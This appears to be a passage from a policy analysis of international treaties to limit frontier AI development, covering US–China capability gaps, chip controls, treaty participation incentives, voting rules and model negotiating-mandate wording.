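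The landmine treaty is better evidence against the charge. Italy, which had been one of the world's largest producers and exporters of the mines, joined. Belarus and Ukraine also joined and had to pay to destroy the millions of mines in their stockpiles. The largest military powers stayed out, but the treaty required many of its members to do something expensive.

A cap on training compute could easily attract a hundred states that it would not constrain. A government with no company able to train a model above 10^24 FLOP gives up nothing by promising that none will, and many such promises would resemble a global standard without stopping any training runs. Supporters can reply that these states would be giving up a future option. Chips and algorithms improve, so a cap that has no effect on a country's companies in 2027 may restrain them in 2032, and governments find it easier to renounce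 a capability before they have an industry that depends on it. Even a modest treaty may also require countries with no AI law to set up a regulator.

The value of such an early promise depends on whether governments keep it when doing so becomes difficult. Any party can leave the AI convention on three months' notice, and five members gave notice to leave the landmine treaty once they thought they might need the mines.

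## Whether an agreement works with a capable state outside it

Supporters of the four procedures disagree about whether an agreement is worth having while the United States, China or both stay outside it. The answer depends mostly on what the agreement requires. Safety standards that cover 95 per cent of frontier development provide most of their benefit without the other 5 per cent, but a cap on training with the same coverage may achieve almost nothing.

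### The same gap under three obligations

A developer that tests its models before release and protects them from theft makes an accident less likely, whatever its competitors do. The benefit of shared safety standards therefore grows roughly with the share of development they cover:

benefit = b × s

Here b is the yearly benefit if every developer followed the standards, and s is the share covered.

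A limit on dangerous training has to stop everyone, because a single system could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If a capable state stays outside, the limit only postpones that system until the outsider can build it:

benefit = v × d

The value of a year's delay is v, and d is the number of years gained. If the most capable outsider keeps up its pace, d is roughly the number of years it trails the leaders. The formula does not include the share of development the agreement covers.

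A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, and it can influence governments that never sign anything:

benefit = b × (s + r × (1 − s))

The new term, r, is how far outsiders follow the norm, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they behave like members.

Suppose a treaty covers 95 per cent of frontier development, and the other 5 per cent belongs to one state whose best laboratory is as advanced as the leading ones. Let b and v both be 100, and let the outsider follow the norm two-fifths of the way.

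| Obligation | Calculation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety standards | 100 × 0.95 | 95 |
| Limit on dangerous training | 100 × 0 | 0 |
| Norm | 100 × (0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05) | 97 |

The limit is worth nothing because the outsider builds the dangerous system at the same time as someone would have built it without the limit. If the same state were a year behind, the limit would be worth 100 and the other two results would not change. The limit could also do harm if the outsider is less careful than the companies it overtakes.

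The 95 for standards is probably too high, because it treats all development as equally risky. If the 5 per cent at the frontier accounted for half the danger, s would be 0.5 and the standards would be worth 50. The norm would then be worth 70, with 20 of that coming from the outsider's partial restraint instead of 2.

### Which states are decisive now

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. If AI development is distributed in the same way as computing power, safety standards would miss most of it without the United States and about a tenth of it without China.

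China matters far more to a training cap than a tenth would suggest, because its companies are only months behind. Epoch AI compares the best models from each country on an index that combines many benchmarks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a test of one leading Chinese model by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are Chinese.

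| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the US frontier, since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 and leading US models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
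| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which briefly seemed to close the gap with US models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the top American models in tests of front-end coding. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it weaker at hacking. It reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap in scores at about 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record, but a few points can take months to make up.

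An agreement that also controlled the supply of chips would still need Taiwan and the Netherlands, since China makes few advanced chips of its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory in 2028 as China could supply, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. South Korean companies make most of this memory, so South Korea's cooperation could matter almost as much as Taiwan's.

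A government with no frontier laboratory could also undermine a cap if its country is on a smuggling route and it neglects its customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI thinks the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

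### How much time a halt would gain

In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Measurements from 2026 support this estimate, ranging from four to eight months.

The six months cover only the time until a Chinese company reaches the point where the Americans stopped. After that, the company would have to advance without newer American models to learn from. Chinese developers have used distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that American safeguards against distillation have helped to delay the next flagship model of Z.AI, another Chinese company. If Chinese developers slowed down without newer American models, an American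 halt would gain somewhat more than six months. It would gain less if American researchers and investors moved to countries where the work was still legal.

If the United States and China halted together, Scher and colleagues expect that the next most capable actor would catch up "likely in a couple of years". They add that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence. Nobody seems to regularly measure the best model made outside both countries, so the catch-up estimate can only be checked indirectly.

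Computing power alone would not hold a third country back for long. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. A country with 1 per cent of that, running its chips at 40 per cent of their rated speed, could use 10^24 FLOP, the strict limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, in about four hours. A frontier model needs much more, but the outsider's position would improve each year. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. An outsider that benefited fully from both trends would multiply its effective compute by 7.5 each year. The time it needs to reach a fixed target is then:

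years = ln(1/f) ÷ ln(7.5)

where f is the fraction of the necessary compute it has at the start. With a fiftieth, it would need just under two years. With a tenth, it would need 14 months.

The members would try to slow both trends by restricting research and chip exports. If they completely stopped the growth in the outsider's hardware, an outsider starting with a fiftieth would need three and a half years. But it could start from a Chinese open-weight model a few months behind the frontier, and no halt can recall copies already downloaded. American companies, however, own much of the computing power in third countries, and Washington could order them to cut off access. "A couple of years" therefore looks plausible if the coalition controls chips as well as training, but optimistic if it relies on its own restraint.

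Even two years would be far less time than Scher and colleagues want. They think a five-year pause might not be enough and want an agreement that could last for decades. Two years would mainly give the United States and China a chance to bring in the remaining states.

### Leaving before an outsider catches up

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for leaving a cap, based on a scenario in which the NATO states and China have signed. A state outside the treaty that was well behind has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Finke assumes that the members can neither prevent nor predict this. The fastest current plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre allows 12 months, but Finke uses the record construction time of four months. A member that gave notice on the first day of construction would be free of the cap on the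 day the outsider could begin training.

This leaves no time for detection. If a member's intelligence agencies took six weeks to notice the site, the member would still be bound for six weeks after the outsider was ready. To avoid this, the notice period could be no longer than the construction time minus the detection time, or about two and a half months in this case.

Finke also assumes a fairly high cap, roughly what one American data centre now contributes to a frontier run. Under the 10^24 FLOP limit, about 320 H100s could complete a run in three months, and a company could install them in an existing building within weeks. Construction times would then have little bearing on how soon an outsider could reach the limit, though they would still affect how soon it could reach the frontier.

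If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Members could then try to rely on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which allows a state to leave a treaty after some fundamental changes of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider on course to overtake the members could count as such a change. But the article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had debated the danger of outsiders could hardly claim that they had not foreseen it.

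A withdrawal clause protects a member's position in the race but does not preserve the delay, because members respond to one state's training by resuming their own.

### Why states stay outside

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), by the economist Scott Barrett, studies how to keep states in a treaty when nobody can force them to join. It calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

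Suppose ten identical states are considering a safety rule. A state that follows it loses 5 but gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 2. No state would follow the rule alone, but if all ten did, each would gain 20 − 5 = 15. A treaty among all ten is unstable, because a state that left would avoid the loss of 5 and give up only 2 in benefits. Members would keep leaving until three remained, each gaining 6 − 5 = 1. If one of those left, the other two would each lose 5 for a benefit of 4 and would drop the rule. The state that left would then lose its gain of 1, so all three stay. The seven outsiders gain 6 each without following the rule. Together the ten states gain 45, when they could have gained 150.

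Barrett found that a treaty tends to keep many members only when it achieves little. If the benefit in the example were 0.55 instead of 2, all ten states would stay, because if one left, the remaining nine could not cover their costs. But the ten would gain only 5 in total.

The theory suggests several remedies:

- **Minimum participation.** If the treaty takes effect only when all ten states join, a state that refuses gives up 15. But the other nine could still gain 13 each by going ahead without it, so it may not believe that they would abandon the treaty. An entry-into-force threshold has the same weakness when the states that set it would rather waive it.
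- **Benefits for members only.** A state that joins gives up 3, the cost of 5 minus its own benefit of 2. Anything worth more than 3 that outsiders cannot have would bring it in. In an AI treaty, this might be access to advanced models or computing capacity.
- **Trade limits on outsiders.** A loss of more than 3 has the same effect. The loss usually grows with membership, so if an outsider loses 0.5 for every member, joining pays once there are seven. A minimum-participation rule can get the treaty to that number.

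The example fits safety standards better than a training cap, because it assumes that each additional member adds the same benefit. A cap is closer to the goals Barrett discusses in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) that depend on the least cooperative state, such as the eradication of smallpox. A government that feared its own most advanced AI system would accept a cap if it trusted the others to keep to it, but one that expected to control the system and profit from it would want every other state to stop while it continued. Governments' beliefs about the danger may therefore matter more for a cap than any benefit the treaty offers them.

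### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used all of these remedies. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption. It later gave developing members money from the fund that helped bring in China and India. Members also had to stop importing the chemicals from outsiders, and later stop exporting to them. They later banned imports from outsiders of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. An outsider was exempt from these trade bans if it could show it was complying with the protocol's limits.

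Every UN member has since joined the protocol. Researchers often cite the trade limits as the reason South Korea joined in 1992. But the fund was also attracting members in those years, industry was developing substitutes, and the American government had calculated that the United States would gain from cutting its use of the chemicals even if it acted alone. The protocol is good evidence that the whole package worked, but weaker evidence for the trade limits alone.

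The export controls in Scher and colleagues' plan would work in a similar way, and the United States has begun something close to a test of them. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has restricted Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, and Z.AI's flagship may be delayed until 2027 or later. A delay of that size would be useful under a cap. But Washington has not tied the rule to limits on training, so its effects can show only whether such measures slow an outsider, not whether they persuade it to join.

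The same measures would be much weaker against the United States. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could slow its supply of new chips, but it already has most of the world's computing power. Limits on AI services would also be harder to enforce than limits on chips. The ozone treaty's members considered banning goods, such as electronics, that were made with ozone-depleting chemicals but no longer contained them. They dropped the idea because customs officers could not tell these goods apart from others. A regulator would have the same trouble working out how a foreign company had trained the model behind its website.

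### A nuclear ban without the nuclear powers

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a difficult precedent for adopting an agreement by vote without the states it is aimed at. The General Assembly opened the negotiations in December 2016 by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The conference adopted the treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, voted against; its parliament had pressed the government to attend. The treaty took effect in January 2021. Finke counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons.

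On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France announced that they would never join and that the treaty could not contribute to customary law. The treaty covers none of the world's warheads, and it has not visibly delayed any nuclear programme. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated China's arsenal at about 270 warheads in 2017 and at least 600 in 2025.

Any benefit so far must come from the norm. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced in 2018 that it would sell its investments in companies that make nuclear weapons, and supporters see decisions like this as the start of a wider stigma. But no nuclear-armed government has changed its plans in response, so r is close to zero. The landmine treaty had more effect on some states outside it, partly because their armies could manage without the mines.

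The treaty's exit rules also suit states that have nothing to give up. A member must give 12 months' notice to withdraw, and if it is in an armed conflict, it remains bound until the conflict ends. A frontier AI power would be unlikely to accept such terms when a rival could build a data centre in four months.

An AI treaty without the United States and China could have one advantage over the nuclear ban treaty. The nuclear powers need nothing from the ban's members to maintain their arsenals, whereas American and Chinese AI companies depend on chips, memory and chipmaking machines from a few other countries. If those countries joined and were willing to use that dependence as leverage, the AI treaty would have much better prospects than the nuclear ban. A treaty joined mainly by states without such industries would probably do no better than the ban.

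### Evidence that would settle the question

For a training cap, the most useful missing figure is how far the best model made outside the United States and China trails the frontier. It would have to distinguish models trained from scratch from those built on Chinese or American ones. If the gap were two years or more, a joint halt could gain the time that Scher and colleagues expect, but if it were six months, the halt's success would already depend on a third state.

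The new American chip rule should provide evidence during 2027. If China's lag grows from about seven months to more than a year, supply limits can slow even the strongest outsider. If the lag stays the same while Chinese companies lose computing power, a coalition that relied on controlling chips would gain less time than it hoped.

The case for standards depends on where the accidents happen. Regulators would need incident reports sorted by whether the developer was following the standards, since a small uncovered share might cause most of the harm. To make the case for norms, researchers would have to find an outsider that changed its conduct after the treaty, gave something up to do so, and acted for reasons connected with the treaty. An outsider may have changed before the treaty existed, as the United States did when it stopped exporting landmines five years before the ban. A Chinese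 company that began publishing safety tests in a treaty's format because foreign customers demanded them would be a fairly clear example of a norm working.

It is harder to find out whether a government fears these systems enough to honour a cap. Speeches at the UN are poor evidence, because a government gives nothing up by making them. Stopping one of its own companies from training a more capable model, before any treaty required it to, would be much stronger evidence.

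## Whether voting rules matter when only a few states are decisive

A sceptic can grant everything said for consensus or for voting and still regard the choice as a distraction. On this view the United States and China will decide whether a strict limit on frontier AI works, whatever rule the negotiators adopt. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- No treaty binds a state without its consent.
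- A strict limit fails unless certain states accept it.
- Those states therefore hold a veto over an effective limit under every decision rule.

The premise about consent is a fair description of the law, as even its critics accept. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman argues in *Against Consent* that international law relies too heavily on consent, because any country can avoid a rule it dislikes by withholding agreement. But a state can consent in advance to decisions it has not seen. If it ratifies a treaty whose council votes on technical limits, it accepts that it may lose some of those votes. The premise therefore applies fully to joining a treaty, but much less to what the members decide afterwards.

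The premise that only a few states are decisive is true of a training cap, but less so of safety standards. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In a separate post, MIRI's team argues that a halt could work without worldwide adoption if the participating states controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services. Fewer states would then be decisive, but the United States would still be one of them.

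If both premises hold, no voting rule can take the veto away from the decisive states. But this doesn't settle how many other states also get a veto, or whether the rule affects what the decisive states choose.

### What a rule can do to the odds

If each state independently accepts a given text with probability 0.99, the chance that all *n* accept is 0.99^n. This is 98 per cent for two states, 28 per cent for the 128 parties to the CCW and 14 per cent for the UN's 193 members.

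Now suppose the United States and China each accept with probability only 0.3. Both then accept 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). No voting rule can raise the chance of an effective agreement above that, though a rule can lower it.

| Procedure | Calculation | Chance of an effective agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus among 193 states | 0.09 × 0.99^191 | 1.3 per cent |
| Consensus among 128 states | 0.09 × 0.99^126 | 2.5 per cent |
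| A two-thirds vote among 193 states | 0.09 × almost 1 | 9 per cent |
| Agreement between the two alone | 0.09 | 9 per cent |

The choice of rule can therefore make a sevenfold difference. But if each of the two powers were to accept with probability 0.5, the ceiling would rise to 25 per cent, a larger gain in percentage points than any change of rule could bring.

Assuming that states decide independently makes consensus look worse than it is, because governments often act with their allies and regional groups. If the other states acted as 20 blocs, each accepting with probability 0.99, all of them would accept 82 per cent of the time, and consensus would produce an effective agreement 7.4 per cent of the time instead of 1.3 per cent. On the other hand, the average can be 0.99 even if one government has its own objection and accepts only half the time. That government would halve the chance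 of an agreement under consensus but make almost no difference to a vote.

For the two decisive states, the bias could go either way. If *r* is the correlation between their decisions, the chance that both accept is 0.09 + 0.21*r*. An accident that frightened both states might push *r* to 0.5 and the chance to about 20 per cent. Rivalry might make *r* negative, because Beijing often dislikes a text that suits Washington, and at −0.2 the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The chance that both accept can never exceed 30 per cent, which is each state's individual chance of accepting.

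All these figures hold each power's willingness fixed across the two rules, but whether it would stay fixed is the main dispute between their supporters. Defenders of consensus expect a decisive state to be less willing in a forum that can outvote it. In the table, each power's probability of being willing would have to fall from 0.30 to 0.16 before a vote did worse than consensus among 128 states. If the other states move in 20 blocs, it would only have to fall to 0.27. The case for voting therefore depends a good deal on how often a minor state would actually block.

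### When minor states block

In 2009 the members of the Conference on Disarmament, including the United States and China, agreed to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. Pakistan then withdrew its support and used the consensus rule to keep the talks from starting, much as India had blocked the nuclear test ban in 1996. In 2024 India led a few members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in blocking an investment agreement that more than 120 others wanted to add to the WTO's rules.

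The best evidence on the other side also comes from trade. Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power* (2002) studies how the WTO and its predecessor, the GATT, reached consensus. Members had equal rights on paper, which governed how trade rounds were launched. But the United States and the European Community dominated the agenda and used their power to close the rounds, "invisibly weighting" the process. At the end of the round that created the WTO, the two left the old GATT and joined the new organisation, so any country that did not accept the whole package would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets.

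If Washington and Beijing agreed on a training cap and pushed hard for it, most small states would probably not block it for long. A small state's veto is more dangerous when one of the two powers is lukewarm, because that power can let the small state object, avoid the blame and never reveal whether it would have accepted the cap. Several nuclear powers may have been content to let Pakistan object for them in this way.

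### What a decisive state has to answer

A veto rules out some texts but usually leaves several that could succeed. Suppose the United States would accept any training cap of 10^25 FLOP or higher, and China any cap of 10^24 or higher. Both would accept 10^25, 10^26 or 10^27. Whoever writes the first draft has a good chance of deciding which of these becomes the basis for the talks. Under consensus, the chair has to write a draft that the most reluctant delegation will accept. A chair who can call a vote may start from 10^25 and leave the United States to argue for a higher cap.

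A vote also makes refusal more visible. The official record of November's Geneva conference did not name the objectors, whereas a recorded vote in the General Assembly shows how each government voted. *Abiding by the Vote* (Schneider and Slantchev, 2013) analyses voting among states that can ignore both their own vote and the result, and can spend resources for or against the proposal. In its model, voting lets states communicate their preferences. A government that loses by 160 votes learns something about how many others might act without it, but it would learn much more from a vote for sanctions, because voting for a resolution requires little of a state.

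A voting rule may be most useful for speeding up negotiations. Negotiators with a deadline and a fallback vote can finish a text even while the decisive states are unwilling to sign it. If an accident changed the minds of the US and Chinese governments, they could start from a finished draft, as the test-ban negotiators did in 1963.

A sceptic can answer that a government that does not mind being isolated will ignore both the draft and the vote. The United States has lost several lopsided votes on AI in the General Assembly without visibly changing its policy. But those votes required very little of it, so they are a weak test of the claim.

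### Vetoes at home

Even when a decisive state's negotiators agree to a treaty, its domestic institutions may reject it. Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of 100 senators can block one. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty by 51 votes to 48. In 2012 a convention on the rights of disabled people received 61 votes in favor and 38 against, five short of the two-thirds it needed.

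Domestic ratification further lowers the maximum chance of an effective agreement. If the American president accepts a text with probability 0.3 and the Senate then consents half the time, the United States joins with probability 0.15. If China's probability of joining stays at 0.3, the maximum falls from 9 to 4.5 per cent. In China, the standing committee of the national legislature ratifies important treaties, but it is very unlikely to defy the party leadership.

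A president can avoid the two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement, which needs either a simple majority in both houses of Congress or, for some subjects, no vote. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote and has since left it twice. China would have to weigh that record before giving up anything it could not quickly rebuild.

A domestic veto can help a negotiator. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in 1988 that governments often get better terms when they can credibly say their legislature will reject a concession, though they also run a higher risk of getting no agreement. An American delegation could cite likely Senate opposition when asking for stricter inspections in China. China's negotiators have no comparably independent legislature to cite.

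### Two drafts for changing the limits

Decision rules matter again once a treaty is in force, because its technical limits go out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, then after 30 days a fixed cap allows capabilities that would have needed 9 per cent more compute when the cap was set. This rises to 31 per cent more after 90 days and 27 times as much after three years.

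MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets up a 15-member council. MIRI's other draft, published by Scher and colleagues in November 2025, instead gives control to the United States and China.

| Decision | Fifteen-member draft | US–China draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | The five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
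| Changing a technical limit | By majority, if 24 hours pass without consensus | Either member can veto |
| Emergency change | Lasts 30 days, then needs a majority | Lasts 30 days, then needs both members |
| Short-notice inspection of a suspected site | By majority | Both members must approve |
| Amending the main text | All parties must accept | The council alone decides, by consensus |

Both drafts let the head of a technical body change a limit immediately when waiting would be a security risk. These emergency powers cover the compute thresholds, the size at which a chip cluster needs monitoring and the boundaries of forbidden research. If someone discovered a method that cut the compute needed for a dangerous model tenfold, the director-general could lower the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP the same day. A month later, eight of the 15 members could keep the new cap over Chinese and American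 objections under one draft, while either government could let it lapse under the US–China draft. Neither article specifies whether the director-general could reissue the change on the thirty-first day.

The authors chose the 15-member council to illustrate a world in which many governments recognise the danger, and modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor nuclear facilities. They acknowledged that so much central authority requires trust, and that a deal between two powers would require each to give up less autonomy. The US–China draft takes this two-power approach, on the ground that decision-making should reflect where power over AI already lies. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the council's membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two powers.

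Scher and colleagues also value the double veto because neither government could loosen the limits alone under short-term pressure. This is an advantage over the other draft, where the eight votes that can tighten a cap can also relax it. But a veto preserves the default outcome, which varies by decision. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so a refusal by either side stops the run. When the council is considering a lower cap, a refusal leaves the old one in place while algorithms improve. A refusal could also leave a suspected site uninspected, since each country could block inspections on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country gather its own intelligence.

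The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids the problem by reversing the default. A short-notice inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An AI agreement could similarly keep emergency limits in place until both powers agreed to lift them.

### Whether an outvoted power would comply

Majority voting on the 15-member council would allow more decisions than giving the United States and China vetoes, but many of those decisions would lack the support of a decisive state. Suppose each member independently favours a proposed change with probability 0.7. With the two vetoes, the change passes 49 per cent of the time. Under majority voting, it passes 95 per cent of the time, but in about half of those cases the United States, China or both have voted against it. The council would then depend on states that voted against the change to comply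 with it.

Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model votes that no outside authority enforces. An outvoted government complies only if it values future cooperation more than disobeying now. Their two-country illustration fits a US–China council quite well. A joint measure gives each country a benefit of 1, and costs 0.5 to a country that favours it and 1.2 to one that opposes it. If they disagree but both carry it out, the supporter gains 0.5 and the opponent loses 0.2, for a combined gain of 0.3.

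A rule that let either country order the measure would thus do better on average than a double veto. If each is equally likely to be in favour or opposed every time, and their views are independent, the rule is worth 0.2 per decision to each country, against 0.125 with vetoes. The opponent can still save 0.2 by disobeying. If disobedience would end all cooperation, it should comply as long as

0.2 ≤ 0.2 × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

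where δ, the discount factor, is the value today of a gain one decision later, on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition holds when δ is at least 0.5. Below that, the outvoted country defects and only the double veto works.

Maggi and Morelli find that majority rule suits organisations that make decisions often and whose members expect to stay and usually want similar things. They find that payments to outvoted members can help sustain it. For some values of δ, the weight members place on the future, the best arrangement is unanimity on high-stakes questions and majority voting on the rest. They suspect, but do not prove, that when members differ in power, the best system may give vetoes only to the strongest.

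Few technical limits have higher stakes than a training cap. A government that thought one more training run would put it permanently ahead would have little reason to care about the next vote, so its δ would be close to zero. The 15-member council would then be weakest in the emergency it was designed for. It would probably work better for chip definitions, reporting forms and inspection methods, which come up often and rarely decide a race.

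This division has some historical support. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes how technical unions in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries moved to majority voting while diplomats mostly kept unanimity. The unions had limited powers, and experts accepted defeat more readily than diplomats did. Members of an AI council would know which companies a compute threshold affected, so they might find defeat harder to accept even if the council called the threshold a technical matter.

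### Silence as consent, and separate majorities

In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) survey the main voting systems and find fault with all of them, because it is hard to make decisions efficiently while also protecting every member's legitimate interests. Several compromises between a veto and a simple majority could still suit an AI agreement.

Under tacit acceptance, a change takes effect on a set date unless enough members object. The fifteen-member draft applies a version of this to amendments that the council recommends, which pass unless a party rejects them within 90 days. A government can no longer block a change by failing to ratify it, but a single objection is still a veto. The main convention on safety at sea makes changes to its technical rules harder to block. They take effect unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with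 at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. However, a state that objects is exempt from the change, and the process normally takes at least 18 months. A fixed compute cap could become five times looser in that time.

Exemptions would be a serious problem for a cap. The World Health Organization's health regulations also treat silence as consent, and in July 2025 the United States used its right to reject a set of amendments that most other members accepted. Tacit acceptance overcomes inertia, which may be the main obstacle among 150 members with little at stake, but it does not stop a decisive state from rejecting a rule it opposes.

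A double majority requires separate majorities in two groups. If the council of the International Coffee Organization cannot reach consensus, it can decide with the support of 70 per cent of the exporting members that vote and 70 per cent of the importing members that vote. An AI treaty could put the states with frontier developers in one group and all other members in the other. If the developer group contained only the United States and China, a 70 per cent threshold would require both votes, so each would keep its veto. The other members would gain a collective veto, which Scher and colleagues do not give them. If the developer group had five states, four votes would be enough, and neither the United States nor China could block a change alone. Both would presumably fight over which states counted as developers.

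The Montreal Protocol combines a double majority with decisions that bind even the parties that voted against them. A two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the protocol already covers. The change binds every party six months after notification, without ratification. The parties appear never to have needed such a vote, so the protocol shows that states will accept such a rule but not that an outvoted power would comply with the decision.

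A council could also let members oppose a change without blocking it. Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* (2018) summarises research on systems in which a veto is a separate choice from voting no. Under such a system, Washington could vote against a new threshold it had doubts about and save its veto for one it would refuse to apply.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would come from comparing how the same government negotiates on the same subject under different rules, and talks on autonomous weapons could provide it. If the General Assembly opened treaty talks with voting as a fallback while the CCW's experts kept working by consensus, researchers could compare what Russia and the United States proposed in each. A boycott of the Assembly's talks would support the defenders of the veto. If either government attended and made concessions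 it had refused in the CCW, that would be good evidence that the voting rule changes what a decisive state will accept.

Researchers could already improve the probability estimates. UN voting records show how closely governments vote in blocs. Researchers could also count how often a minor state has blocked a text that every decisive state wanted, which would show how common an obstacle such vetoes are. Counting only formal objections would miss some cases, because diplomats often drop a proposal before anyone formally objects.

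The evidence on decisions inside an agreement lacks a case in which a major power lost a vote on something it cared about, could have ignored the result, and complied anyway. A US–China body could try this on a small scale by letting either side add a type of incident to the list that both must report. If each side kept reporting the types of incident that only the other had wanted listed, the two governments would have some reason to trust the same rule for a training limit.

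## Writing a mandate and combining the options

Several governments have called for international action on frontier AI since September 2026, but none appears to have published a mandate for negotiating it. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution". The institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore all options, including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. The earlier call asks states to explore an institution, which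 doesn't require them to negotiate one, and it contains neither the word "binding" nor "treaty", although Garekar describes it as a call for binding oversight.

### Model wording

A mandate could be much more specific and still fit on a page. This version is for a General Assembly resolution that sets up a negotiating committee.

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | The committee shall negotiate a treaty to prevent the loss of human control over frontier AI and its use for mass harm. |
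| Legal form | The treaty shall bind its parties. It shall consist of a framework convention and a first protocol, which the committee shall adopt together. |
| Scope | The treaty shall cover the training, internal use and release of general-purpose models above a compute threshold, whoever trains them. It shall not regulate weapons or military operations. |
| Technical limits | Fifteen states, including the five with the most AI computing power, shall draft the protocol's limits. If they disagree, they shall submit two versions. The committee may accept a version or return it with reasons. |
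| Participation | Every state may take part. Companies, scientists and civil society groups may attend and speak. The committee shall decide objections to observers by majority. The regular UN budget shall pay for the sessions. |
| Chair | The chair shall issue a draft within six months. Delegates shall work from it unless a majority objects. |
| Decisions | The committee shall seek consensus. If the Bureau finds, by majority, that efforts have failed, two-thirds of the states present and voting may decide. |
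| Deadline | The committee shall adopt the treaty within 24 months of its first meeting. The Assembly may extend this once, by six months. |
| Failure | If the committee misses the deadline, the chair shall publish the latest draft. Any group of states may then adopt it and open it to all. |
| Emergency | After a serious AI incident, the committee shall meet within seven days if 20 states ask. It may adopt an interim protocol on warning and assistance. |

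### What each clause takes away from a holdout

A holdout can fulfil a mandate to "discuss" or "explore" just by attending. A mandate to "elaborate" is stronger because delegates have to write something, though they need not agree on its purpose. Russia refused the verb "negotiate" in the CCW, even though a state that accepts it can still reject every draft.

A mandate that leaves the legal form vague lets a holdout argue for a political declaration until the end of the talks, but it can also bring in states that would refuse a clear one. In Durban in 2011, governments agreed to work towards "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force" on climate change, which the United States and India could both accept. The result was the Paris Agreement of 2015, which obliges its parties to set emissions targets but not to meet them. A similar formula might work for incident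 reporting, but it would be nearly useless for a training cap, because no government would hold back its companies in return for a target that its rival was free to miss.

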